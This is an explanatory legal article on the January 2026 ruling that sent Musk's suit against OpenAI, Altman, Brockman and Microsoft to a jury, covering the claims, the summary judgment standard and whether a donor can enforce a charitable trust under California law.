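# The January 2026 ruling that sent Musk v. OpenAI to a jury

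## The dispute and the lawsuit before January 2026

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit about whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wronged Elon Musk, one of its founders and first donors, when it turned from a charity into a business. Musk filed it in August 2024 in the federal court in Oakland, California. He sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft, which had put billions into OpenAI's commercial arm. On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman could go to trial, along with one of the three claims against Microsoft. A jury heard the case that spring and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

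The ruling of 15 January (the "January order") is formally titled *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. By then Musk had filed three versions of his complaint in Oakland, and 11 of the 26 claims in the longest version were no longer part of the case.

### The founding and Musk's money

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk and Altman became co-chairs of its board. The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people. Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its property may be used only for charitable purposes and nobody may profit privately from it. OpenAI must also try to make its technology open source, meaning free for anyone to use and adapt, "when applicable", a phrase that leaves it considerable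 discretion.

Sources differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. In the January order, Gonzalez Rogers put the total at approximately $38 million, counting gifts of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. Without the rent, the total is about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts, so he can't have given in every quarter of those two years. In his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk claimed "more than $44 million in cash alone", made up of over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, and further payments until September 2020. His lawyer has put the total at about $45 million, the figure given in O'Brien and Ortutay's *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (2025).

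The higher numbers come from Musk's side and from early in the case, when OpenAI had no reason to dispute them. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers described "$44+ million" as undisputed. The lower number, $38 million, comes from exhibits that the parties filed for the January ruling, and Musk also testified to it, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Gonzalez Rogers never reconciled the figures, but $38 million has better support. All of these figures are far below what people once believed. OpenAI announced at its launch that Musk had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion, and he wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

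### The quarrel and the changes of structure

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost more than donations could bring in. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". They also disagreed about who would be in charge. O'Brien and Ortutay describe emails in which Musk sought to become chief executive and two co-founders objected that he would hold too much power. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it stayed a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman gave him the assurances on which his fraud claim later depended. He resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

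OpenAI announced its first for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Its investors could earn a return up to a cap, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees then moved to the new entity. In 2024 OpenAI set out to free the business from the nonprofit's control. It partly retreated on 5 May 2025, when it promised that the nonprofit would stay in charge and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyers dismissed the new plan as a "cosmetic restructuring". OpenAI carried out the plan in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft with 27 percent. Mekelburg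 and Burnson (2026) noted that the change made it easier to raise capital and perhaps to go public.

According to Musk, Altman sought his support by exploiting his fear of AI and promising a charity that would share its technology. Musk supplied money, his name and much of the early recruiting. Altman and Brockman, he says, then moved everything of value into companies from which they could profit, with Microsoft's help.

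OpenAI says that Musk wanted to run the organisation as a for-profit inside Tesla, left when he did not get this, and turned against it once it succeeded without him. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of building a direct competitor (his AI company xAI, founded in 2023) while attacking OpenAI through the press, lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets.

Both accounts could be largely true. Musk could have given money because of a promise, seen it broken, and sued mainly because he now owns a rival. OpenAI's account is more relevant to whether to believe Musk and what a court should award him than to whether anyone broke a promise.

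### How such a case proceeds, and what a charitable trust is

An American civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and the legal claims, or counts, based on them. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, for which the judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Claims that pass go into discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. After that, a party may ask for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without trial because there is no genuine dispute over any important fact and the law favours that party. Any remaining claims go to trial, where a judge or jury decides for the first time whether they are true.

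The central claim in the case is breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is created when someone, called the settlor, gives property for a specific charitable purpose that the recipient is then legally bound to follow. With an ordinary gift, a charity may spend the money on anything within its general mission. To find a charitable trust, California courts look for evidence that the settlor intended to create one, property for it to cover, and a charitable purpose. Musk and OpenAI never drew up a contract or deed of gift, so he had to prove the trust from emails and how people behaved.

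### From the state court to 26 claims

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in a California state court in San Francisco, for breach of contract. He withdrew that suit in June without explanation, as Meyer (2025) notes in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*. On 5 August he filed a federal suit with 15 claims. It repeated the first suit's theme in stronger language, including the phrase "textbook tale of altruism versus greed", quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*.

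On 14 November 2024 Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, replaced the earlier complaint with the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which made 26 claims (Insurance Journal, 2024) over 107 pages. xAI joined as a plaintiff, as did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has helped to run several of Musk's businesses and is the mother of four of his children. The new defendants were Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI; Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board; and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. Bonta was named because one of the claims required his participation and he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

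Eight of the 26 counts now concerned competition law. Musk had started with a donor's grievance, but the complaint now also contained a business rival's, which is a large part of why the judge later split the case in two.

### The preliminary injunction

In the same month Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until trial. A plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that without the order he will suffer harm that can't be remedied later, that the balance of fairness favours him, and that the order would serve the public. At the hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and expressed surprise that anyone would give so much money "on a handshake".

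The judge denied Musk and his fellow plaintiffs a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). They had made four requests.

One request was to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from telling investors not to fund competitors. The plaintiffs relied mainly on three news articles and could not produce a sworn statement from any investor to confirm their theory. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. xAI had meanwhile raised over $11 billion, which made it hard to argue that anyone had kept it from raising money. The judge also removed Musk from this claim because any injury was to xAI.

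Another request concerned the overlap between the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023 and Templeton had given up her seat in July 2024, months before the plaintiffs first raised the issue, so there was no continuing wrong to stop. The judge dismissed this claim outright, along with a claim that OpenAI's directors had engaged in self-dealing at the charity's expense. California law lets only certain people bring a self-dealing claim, including current members of the corporation, and Musk and Zilis were former members.

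The remaining request, to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, rested on the charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chance of winning a "toss-up". She went through eight sets of emails and posts and found them suggestive but not enough. On a plain reading, most are weak evidence that Musk attached a condition to his gifts. When Altman described his plan for a nonprofit in June 2015, Musk answered "Agree on all"; other messages are about hiring or his fear of Google's DeepMind. Only the September 2017 message explicitly ties further money to nonprofit status, and by then he had already made most of his gifts. Evidence that he had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit also counted against him.

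She leaned toward Musk on the rest of the test. She wrote that if a trust existed, fairness and the public interest would both favour protecting it, and using publicly subsidised donations to fund a conversion would do irreparable harm. But she noted in a footnote that Musk had weakened his argument about harm three weeks earlier, when he and other investors offered $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets.

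OpenAI won the motion, but the ruling still hurt it. Gonzalez Rogers offered to try the trust claim as early as autumn 2025, while the full case would have had to wait until 2027 or 2028. Meyer quotes Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, calling this a "big win" for Musk because directors who went ahead with a conversion that a court later found illegal could be personally liable. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School was less optimistic about Musk's prospects, and compared a donor without a binding contract to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career.

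### Two phases

At a hearing on 4 April 2025, the judge split the case into two phases. Phase one would cover the claims about OpenAI's nonprofit promises. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported a trial date of 16 March 2026, but the trial began in late April. Phase two, which she put on hold indefinitely, would cover the antitrust claims. The two sides proposed different lists of claims for phase one, and she adopted OpenAI's. The title of Atkins's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (2025) suggests that many expected Microsoft to drop out at this point.

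Microsoft stayed in. On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, went through the phase one claims and threw out these:

| Claim | Why she dismissed it |
|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | No single document formed a contract, and a run of emails from 2015 to 2019 did not add up to one |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | It rested on the same conduct as the implied contract claim; Musk could try again |
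| Aiding and abetting fraud (against Microsoft) | The alleged false promises ended in early 2019, and Microsoft's involvement in the change of structure began that July |
| Interference with contract, aiding fraud and aiding breach of duty (against OpenAI's for-profit companies) | Musk had pleaded that these companies were OpenAI's own instruments, and in California an agent cannot interfere with its principal's contract or abet itself |
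| False advertising under California law | Musk agreed to give money before the public statements appeared, and he had helped to write them |
| Breach of duty to OpenAI itself, and aiding that breach (two counts) | Musk and Zilis, as former members, could not sue on OpenAI's behalf |
| Racketeering and conspiracy (two counts) | Developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not racketeering offences; Musk could try again in part |

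Seven counts survived. Musk kept claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of duty within a relationship of trust that misleads the other party), unjust enrichment, and breach of an implied contract (one that a court infers from conduct). He kept claims against Microsoft for interference with that contract and aiding and abetting a breach of duty to him, along with part of the unjust enrichment count. A toss-up is not strong enough for an injunction but more than meets the standard for surviving a motion to dismiss, so the counts' survival did not mean that the judge viewed his case more favorably than she had in March. OpenAI had already argued that the fraud claim came too late, but the judge said she could not decide this on the record before her.

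### The last changes before summary judgment

Musk filed his *Second Amended Complaint* on 22 May 2025, without Zilis or the attorney general. It lists 21 counts, including an express contract claim that the judge had already dismissed for good. His lawyers conceded this in a footnote but kept the claim because cutting it would have meant rewriting the counts that relied on its allegations. They revised only the claims she had allowed them to amend. In June, OpenAI and Microsoft asked her to dismiss those claims again, and by January 2026 none of them remained in either phase of the case.

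OpenAI first filed its counterclaims on 9 April and filed them again in answer to the new complaint. It accused Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business prospects, chiefly through the $97.4 billion offer. Musk replied that the First Amendment protected what he had done. The counterclaims went into phase two.

OpenAI pleaded 55 defences, and Musk moved to strike them all. In July the judge, frustrated with both sides, struck 16 and complained of "gamesmanship". Law360 reported that the 16 included the defence that Musk had sued too late. If that is right, it is odd, because OpenAI argued the same point at summary judgment six months later, the judge ruled on it without mentioning the July order, and the jury decided the trial on it.

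The last claim to go was implied contract, which Musk dropped on 9 October 2025 after being ordered to choose between it and unjust enrichment. By then, the judge had dismissed seven of the 26 counts of November 2024 without letting him amend them, and three more had failed after she allowed a second attempt. Fifteen counts remained. Nine were deferred to phase two, and OpenAI and Microsoft asked her to reject the other six without a trial.

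## What the judge decided, claim by claim

At a hearing in Oakland on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said the case was "going to trial". On 15 January she issued a written order that allowed five of Musk's claims to go to trial and ended two.

### The hearing of 7 January

The hearing lasted 90 minutes and grew testy at times, according to Newsday. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had too few facts to support his allegations and had sued too late. The judge answered that there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had assured Musk the nonprofit structure would stay. *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (Eslinger, 2026) and New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* both report the remark. She also pointed to a private note from 2017 in which Brockman wrote about switching to a for-profit and making money from it.

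To prove fraud, Musk had to show that Altman and Brockman gave him assurances they did not mean, and that he believed them. The judge said that part of the case depended on "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", which was a large part of her reason for not deciding it herself.

Microsoft's lawyer said there was no evidence that the company had aided and abetted OpenAI, but the judge was not persuaded. *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial* (Swift, 2026) reports that she did, however, say there was "no evidence of a receipt of a benefit by Microsoft from Musk", so Musk could not claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense.

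Musk's lawyers also conceded three points that day. They accepted that he could no longer accuse Microsoft of interfering with a contract, because he had dropped the claim that an implied contract existed. They accepted that his unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft relied on the same evidence and sought the same relief as the aiding and abetting claim. And they agreed that his unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI rested on a contract-like obligation rather than fraud, which gave him two years to sue instead of three.

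The judge did not formally rule from the bench (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). On most points, her written order followed what she had said in court.

### The seven rulings

In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge treated Altman, Brockman and 18 OpenAI entities as one group, the "OpenAI defendants", and dealt with Microsoft separately. The judge made seven rulings on six counts because Musk had brought Count IV against both the OpenAI defendants and Microsoft.

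| Claim | Count | Defendant | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | XVIII | OpenAI defendants | Goes to trial | Musk may sue as a donor, and the evidence conflicts on whether he attached terms to his gifts |
| Constructive fraud | VI | OpenAI defendants | Goes to trial | OpenAI's only argument was that the trust claim failed, and it had not |
| Fraud | VII | OpenAI defendants | Goes to trial | The evidence conflicts on whether Musk relied on the assurances and when he should have seen through them |
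| Unjust enrichment | IV | OpenAI defendants | Goes to trial | The claim does not duplicate the fraud claim, and the evidence conflicts on when Musk learned of the alleged wrong |
| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | XIX | Microsoft | Goes to trial | Internal emails and notes could show that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach |
| Tortious interference with contract | V | Microsoft | Ended | Musk had dropped the contract claim on which it depended |
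| Unjust enrichment | IV | Microsoft | Ended | Musk had no evidence of a contract-like relationship with Microsoft or of a benefit passing directly from him |

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally in someone else's interest. Tortious interference means deliberately causing someone to break a contract with another person.

The two defeats did little harm to Musk's case. The interference claim could no longer succeed after he gave up the implied contract. Despite losing the unjust enrichment claim, he could still ask for Microsoft's gains if he proved that it had aided and abetted a breach, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* noted on the day of the ruling. But he lost a fallback, so everything he wanted from Microsoft in phase one now depended on showing that it knew OpenAI was breaching a duty.

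The five surviving claims did not all face the same scrutiny, because a judge deciding such a motion generally looks only at the weaknesses the defendants raise. OpenAI challenged the trust claim on just two points, Musk's right to sue and the purpose of the alleged trust, and made no separate case against constructive fraud. Microsoft argued only about what it knew, and did not address whether its billions amounted to "substantial assistance", which Musk would also have to prove. The order is therefore a better guide to which of the defendants' arguments failed than to how strong each claim was as a whole.

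### What it means to survive summary judgment

Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts, a judge can grant summary judgment only if there is no "genuine dispute as to any material fact". A fact is material if it could change the result. A dispute about it is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it in favour of the party opposing the motion. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to that party, here Musk, and draw every justified inference in his favour. She may not decide which witness is telling the truth.

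The rule did give the defendants one advantage. Because Musk would have to prove his claims at trial, OpenAI and Microsoft could win without disproving them, by showing that he had no evidence on an essential point. Microsoft defeated the separate unjust enrichment claim in roughly this way.

Elsewhere Musk had some evidence, and under this test that was usually enough to reach trial. The two sides disagreed about what the emails and notes in the January order meant, not whether they existed, and their meaning was for the trial to settle. Gonzalez Rogers let the fraud claim through because she found that a jury could reasonably think Altman or Brockman had lied to Musk, but she did not herself find that they had.

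The trust claim survived because Musk faced an easier test than the one he had failed ten months earlier. To get a preliminary injunction, he had to show that he would probably win, and a toss-up was not enough. In January 2026 the judge asked only whether there was a genuine dispute about the terms he said he had attached to his gifts, and a toss-up met that test.

By January she also had more evidence, including Brockman's private notes and Musk's sworn testimony. The injunction test also has a looser form, which she set out in her March ruling but did not apply separately. Under it, a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the merits can win an injunction if the balance of hardship tips sharply his way and he meets the other requirements. Musk might have had a better chance under that version, since she had said that fairness would favour him if a trust existed.

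In the January order, the judge decided two points herself instead of leaving them to the jury. She ruled that a donor may sue to enforce a charitable trust, which is a question of law, and that Musk did not lose that right by sending his money through intermediaries. OpenAI could ask her to reconsider, but otherwise it would normally have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, because a party usually cannot appeal a refusal of summary judgment immediately.

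### What stayed in phase two

The order did not touch the nine counts that the judge had put on hold in April 2025. Seven of them are about competition:

- Counts VIII and IX allege agreements in restraint of trade and monopolisation under the federal Sherman Act.
- Counts XII and XIV rely on another federal antitrust law, the Clayton Act, which restricts exclusive dealing and bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.
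- Counts X, XI and XIII are claims under California law about restraint of trade, selling below cost and exclusive dealing.

The other two are Count XVI, for unfair competition under California law, and Count XVII, for false advertising under federal law. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk were also pending there. A spring verdict would therefore not end the lawsuit, whoever won.

### The trial date

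By the January hearing, the trial date had moved from 16 to 30 March. At the hearing the judge said she still had to work out some logistics, and Newsday reported that the trial date was unclear. On 13 January she set the trial for 27 April, with 19 court dates running to 22 May, according to MLex's *US trial between Musk, OpenAI set to begin April 27 in Oakland* (2026). AFP's *Musk vs OpenAI trial set for April 27* (2026) gave no reason for the delay. The unfinished logistics are a plausible reason, but that is a guess.

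The court set the new April trial date two days before the 15 January ruling, which contains no trial date. Some press accounts treated the two decisions as one, as if the ruling had sent the case to an April trial.

This date held. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 16 March, Gonzalez Rogers confirmed that jury selection would begin on 27 April and opening statements no earlier than the next day. She gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases on liability, and Microsoft eight. At four and a half hours of evidence and argument a day, that meant between twelve and thirteen days in court.

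In January the judge said she would probably have the jury decide first whether Musk had sued in time, and consider the fraud only if he had. In March she wrote that she would not divide the trial, and that the jury would consider the deadline for each claim. The jury's verdict would be advisory.

### How the parties responded

After the hearing, OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", and said it looked forward to proving this at trial. It repeated those words after the written ruling, adding only that it remained focused on its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft did not respond to requests for comment either time.

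After the hearing, Musk's trial lawyer Steven Molo said he looked forward to presenting "all the evidence of the defendants' wrongdoing". Once the order was out, Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, wrote in an email that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" by OpenAI's leadership. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes the email. Toberoff's claim overstates what the judge wrote. She said that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, and she cited no similar private writing by Altman.

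OpenAI gave its fuller answer on 16 January in a blog post. *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of picking snippets from Brockman's journal, and printed longer extracts around them. The post responded to Musk's court filing and did not mention the ruling, but the judge had also quoted some of the passages OpenAI complained about.

One of those extracts reveals a weakness in the order. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her account of the undisputed facts that Musk had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". According to the call notes that OpenAI published, Musk used that phrase in September 2017 while asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that would be philanthropic in spirit but take the form of a "B-corp or C-corp". (A C-corp is an ordinary company, and the founders used "B-corp" to mean one with a public mission.) He added that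 the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". In those notes he was not insisting that OpenAI stay as it was, although he also sent the ultimatum demanding that it remain a nonprofit that same month.

OpenAI did something similar with Brockman's most damaging line, that he and Sutskever "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". In the longer extract, Brockman goes on to suggest they instead tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. OpenAI argues that he was working out how to avoid a promise he might break. That is a fair reading of the line, but it is harder to apply to his remark, later in the same entry, that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

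OpenAI chose these extracts and left out part of the November entry, so they too were selected to support one side. Even the full notes would probably not have won OpenAI the motion, because a claim goes to trial when the evidence supports both sides. But the notes gave a jury more reason to doubt Musk than someone who read only the January order would expect.

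## Whether a donor can sue over a charitable gift

Before Musk could use this evidence to prove a breach of trust, he had to show he was entitled to bring that claim. In the United States, a donor usually cannot sue a charity over how it uses his money. OpenAI argued that this rule defeated the trust claim regardless of what anyone had promised Musk.

### Why attorneys general police charities

If a trustee squanders a child's inheritance, the child can sue the trustee. A charity serves the public, or a broad group such as the sick, and usually no one in that group has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. Early common law therefore made the attorney general responsible for suing on the public's behalf, and American states still follow this approach.

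Donors normally cannot sue over a gift, because it belongs to the charity once they have made it. In *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit*, Brakman Reiser (2024), who teaches at Brooklyn Law School, explained that donors give up the power to sue along with the money unless the gift agreement reserves it. She was writing about Musk's first suit, in state court, and called him "surely the wrong person to bring it". She defended the rule because lawsuits could drain charities with controversial missions, deter good directors, or let a competitor strip a charity of value. The last concern fits Musk well, since he owns a competitor of OpenAI. But she also doubted that an underfunded attorney general would want to take on several tech billionaires.

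In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing under both Article III of the US Constitution and California law. Article III requires anyone who sues in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. California law separately limits who may enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI said that Musk failed both tests because his money had passed through other charities before reaching OpenAI, and that he would have failed the California test even if he had donated directly.

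In a footnote to her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers accepted for the purposes of that motion that Musk could sue as a settlor, given "the modern trend in that direction". She kept that view in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* and explained her reasoning at length.

### Holt and the "special interest" rule

She started from a 1964 California Supreme Court decision about a medical school. In 1961 the board of the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, a California charity, began turning it into a conventional medical school and took "osteopathic" out of its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided it would not harm the public interest. He had not given the three trustees permission to sue, and he argued that they needed it.

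In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) ruled for the three trustees over one justice's dissent. He wrote that an attorney general may never hear of wrongdoing inside a charity, and may be too busy to act on it unless the public harm is serious. The attorney general in this case had also asked the wrong question, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if some other use would serve the public equally well. Traynor concluded that a trustee "or other person having a sufficient special interest" could also sue.

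*Holt*'s effect on donors' ability to sue is less clear. Traynor wrote that donors who direct their money to certain charitable purposes have an interest of their own, and Gonzalez Rogers relied on that remark. She acknowledged that it was dicta, meaning the court did not need it to decide *Holt*, since the three plaintiffs were sitting trustees and none sued as a donor.

The same opinion also helps OpenAI, because Traynor wrote, quoting an earlier decision, that a person who objects to how trust property is used must be a trustee, a beneficiary, or someone with "some reversionary interest in the trust property". A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the recipient breaks the terms of the gift. Musk had told the court that he had no such right. Gonzalez Rogers answered in a footnote that reading *Holt* to require one "ignores recent trends in the case law".

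### The professorship at UCLA

Her main example of such a trend was a dispute over a professorship. In July 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave the UCLA Foundation $1 million to endow a chair in cardiothoracic surgery. The agreement both sides signed required the professor to be a trained cardiac surgeon with an established record of research, and required that the donor receive accounts and a report every year. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's San Francisco campus. In 2003 the donor sued, alleging that UCLA had given the chair to an unqualified person, over the objections of both the donor and the attorney general, and had refused to transfer the money to San Francisco. UCLA replied that the gift had created a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce.

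In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), the donor lost in the trial court and won on appeal. The appeal court decided that the gift was a contract with a condition attached, not a charitable trust, so the donor could sue on the contract. It added that the donor would also have had standing if the gift had created a trust. The January order says the court rejected UCLA's argument "on the ground that" the attorney general's power does not deprive a donor of standing, but in the original opinion those words follow "we would have reversed".

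Vogel's view on trusts was still a considered one, and it appears in the first paragraph of the opinion, where the court finds that the donor may sue "in either event". But Gonzalez Rogers presented it as the reason for the decision, although the donor would have won without it. *L.B. Research* is therefore weaker support for Musk than her summary suggests. Musk had no signed agreement and no right to annual accounts, and he had dropped his last contract claim three months before she ruled.

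OpenAI argued that the UCLA donor could sue only because its agreement provided for the gift to revert. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another campus and never back to the donor. She was right about that, although Vogel did treat the loss to UCLA as a forfeiture. OpenAI had other authorities too:

- *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 decision of the California Court of Appeal, contains the statement that a settlor without a reversionary interest "lacks standing to bring an action to enforce the trust".
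- In *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016), a federal court in California quoted that statement and said that *L.B. Research* had not changed the rule.
- *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media*, another federal decision from California, reads *L.B. Research* the same way.

Gonzalez Rogers mentioned none of these three cases. She wrote that OpenAI had cited "no new case law" since her earlier ruling, but *Jimirro* was decided in April 2025, a month after that ruling. None of the three bound her, because a federal judge need not follow other trial judges and a remark by one state appeal court does not settle California law. But they show that the point was more contested than a reader of her order would think.

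### Two versions of the Restatement

The strongest part of her argument depends on the *Restatement of Trusts*. Restatements are summaries of court-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. They have no legal force, but courts often adopt their rules. The third version of the *Restatement* reversed the second's position on whether a settlor, the person who creates a trust, can sue to enforce a charitable trust.

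| Rule | Who may sue over a charitable trust | Position of a donor |
|---|---|---|
| Second Restatement, § 391 (1959) | The attorney general or another public officer, a co-trustee, or a person with a special interest | Expressly excluded as settlor |
| Third Restatement, § 94 (2012) | The attorney general or another public officer, a co-trustee or successor trustee, a settlor, or a person with a special interest | Expressly included as settlor |
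| California Corporations Code, § 5142 | The corporation or a member, an officer, a director, the attorney general, or a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Included only with such an interest |

In its comments on section 94, the institute justifies the change by citing "society's interest in honoring reasonable expectations of settlors" and the need for better enforcement. It also says that a settlor has a special interest in seeing the trust's purposes carried out. Under the Third Restatement, then, a donor who created a charitable trust can sue even if the donor kept no right to the money.

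Gonzalez Rogers relied on *Holt* to apply the Third Restatement. She quoted a 2022 California appeal decision, *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous*, for the point that *Holt* made the Second Restatement part of California trust law. She added that California courts now consult the Third Restatement as the updated version, and that the state's Probate Code requires them to follow the common law as it develops. She saw no need for those courts to adopt the new text one provision at a time. On that view, section 94, including its coverage of settlors, is already California law.

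OpenAI replied that no California court had endorsed the change on settlors. Gonzalez Rogers called this an attempt to escape a "straightforward" conclusion, and said "a quick review of California case law" refuted it. She cited four decisions, but did not describe any of them as a suit by a settlor under section 94. In *Carne v. Worthington* (2016), the court said only that California judges "may look to" the Third Restatement for guidance, which leaves them free to reject parts of it. *Autonomous Region* is closer, because the court used section 94 itself and described it as an update. OpenAI pointed out that the plaintiffs in that case were potential beneficiaries of a trust, so the court had no reason to consider settlors.

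Another difficulty with her argument is that if *Holt* brought section 391 into California law, it also brought in the exclusion of settlors. In that case, Musk needed the later text to reverse a rule, not just update it. The American Law Institute's own comment calls the change "a departure from the general insistence of traditional trust doctrine". A court that follows a new edition on most points might still hesitate to adopt so large a change.

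OpenAI's claim was therefore accurate but not decisive. OpenAI cited no California state court that had considered the new rule and rejected it. When a state's highest court has not answered a question, a federal judge must predict its answer, and there are good reasons to expect the California Supreme Court to side with donors. The problems *Holt* identified, an attorney general who lacks information and time, are just as real when a major donor complains. Large donors are also few, so letting them sue would not expose charities to lawsuits from the whole public. Gonzalez Rogers made a reasonable prediction, but she wrote as if California's courts had already settled the point.

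Her second ground was that Musk had a special interest apart from his status as settlor. This partly repeats the first ground, because it relies on the Third Restatement's comment that every settlor has such an interest. She added that Musk had "retained the right to advise the charitable trust", and another comment to section 94 does give standing to a settlor who keeps a power to control or advise the trustee. But the exhibits she cited are the ones she later used to describe his agreements with the intermediaries. Those agreements let him advise the intermediaries about where to send his money, but gave him no power to advise OpenAI, the supposed trustee, about how to spend it. That leaves his claim that he attached conditions to his gifts, which the trial would have to test.

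### The money's route to OpenAI

OpenAI also objected that, legally, Musk had never given it the cash. He first gave through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts tax-deductible donations for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption, and passes the money on. Before Musk gave, YC.org assured him that it would be able to grant the funds to OpenAI. Such donations are deductible only if the sponsor has real control over the money, so a donor cannot use the sponsor as a mere conduit.

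After OpenAI obtained its own exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. With such a fund, the donor gives money to a sponsoring organisation, which is itself a charity, and deducts the gift from his taxable income that year. The sponsoring organisation then owns the money and may invest it. The donor can recommend a charity to receive it, even years later. The sponsoring organisation normally agrees but has no legal duty to, and the donor can never take the money back. Musk's agreements said that his contributions were "unconditional and irrevocable".

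OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund with Schwab Charitable in 2007. He complained that it charged excessive fees and chose poor investments, which left him less to give away. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, held that Pinkert lacked Article III standing because he had no right to control the money, only to advise on its use, and he did not allege that Schwab had ignored his advice. The court therefore did not consider whether he could have sued under California law.

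OpenAI argued more broadly that a donor loses standing because he "gave up title to and control of his donation" for a tax deduction. The January order attributes those words to the appeal court, but the trial judge, Laurel Beeler, wrote them. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Charitable Platform Beats Suit Over Donor Advised Funds* (2021) confirms this by quoting the start of her sentence. The error makes the appeal court's ruling look broader than it was. In *The Door to the Courthouse Finally Closed Shut for DAF Donors*, Woehrle (2022) asked whether *Pinkert* had ended suits by donors to donor-advised funds, and the narrow appeal ruling leaves that question open.

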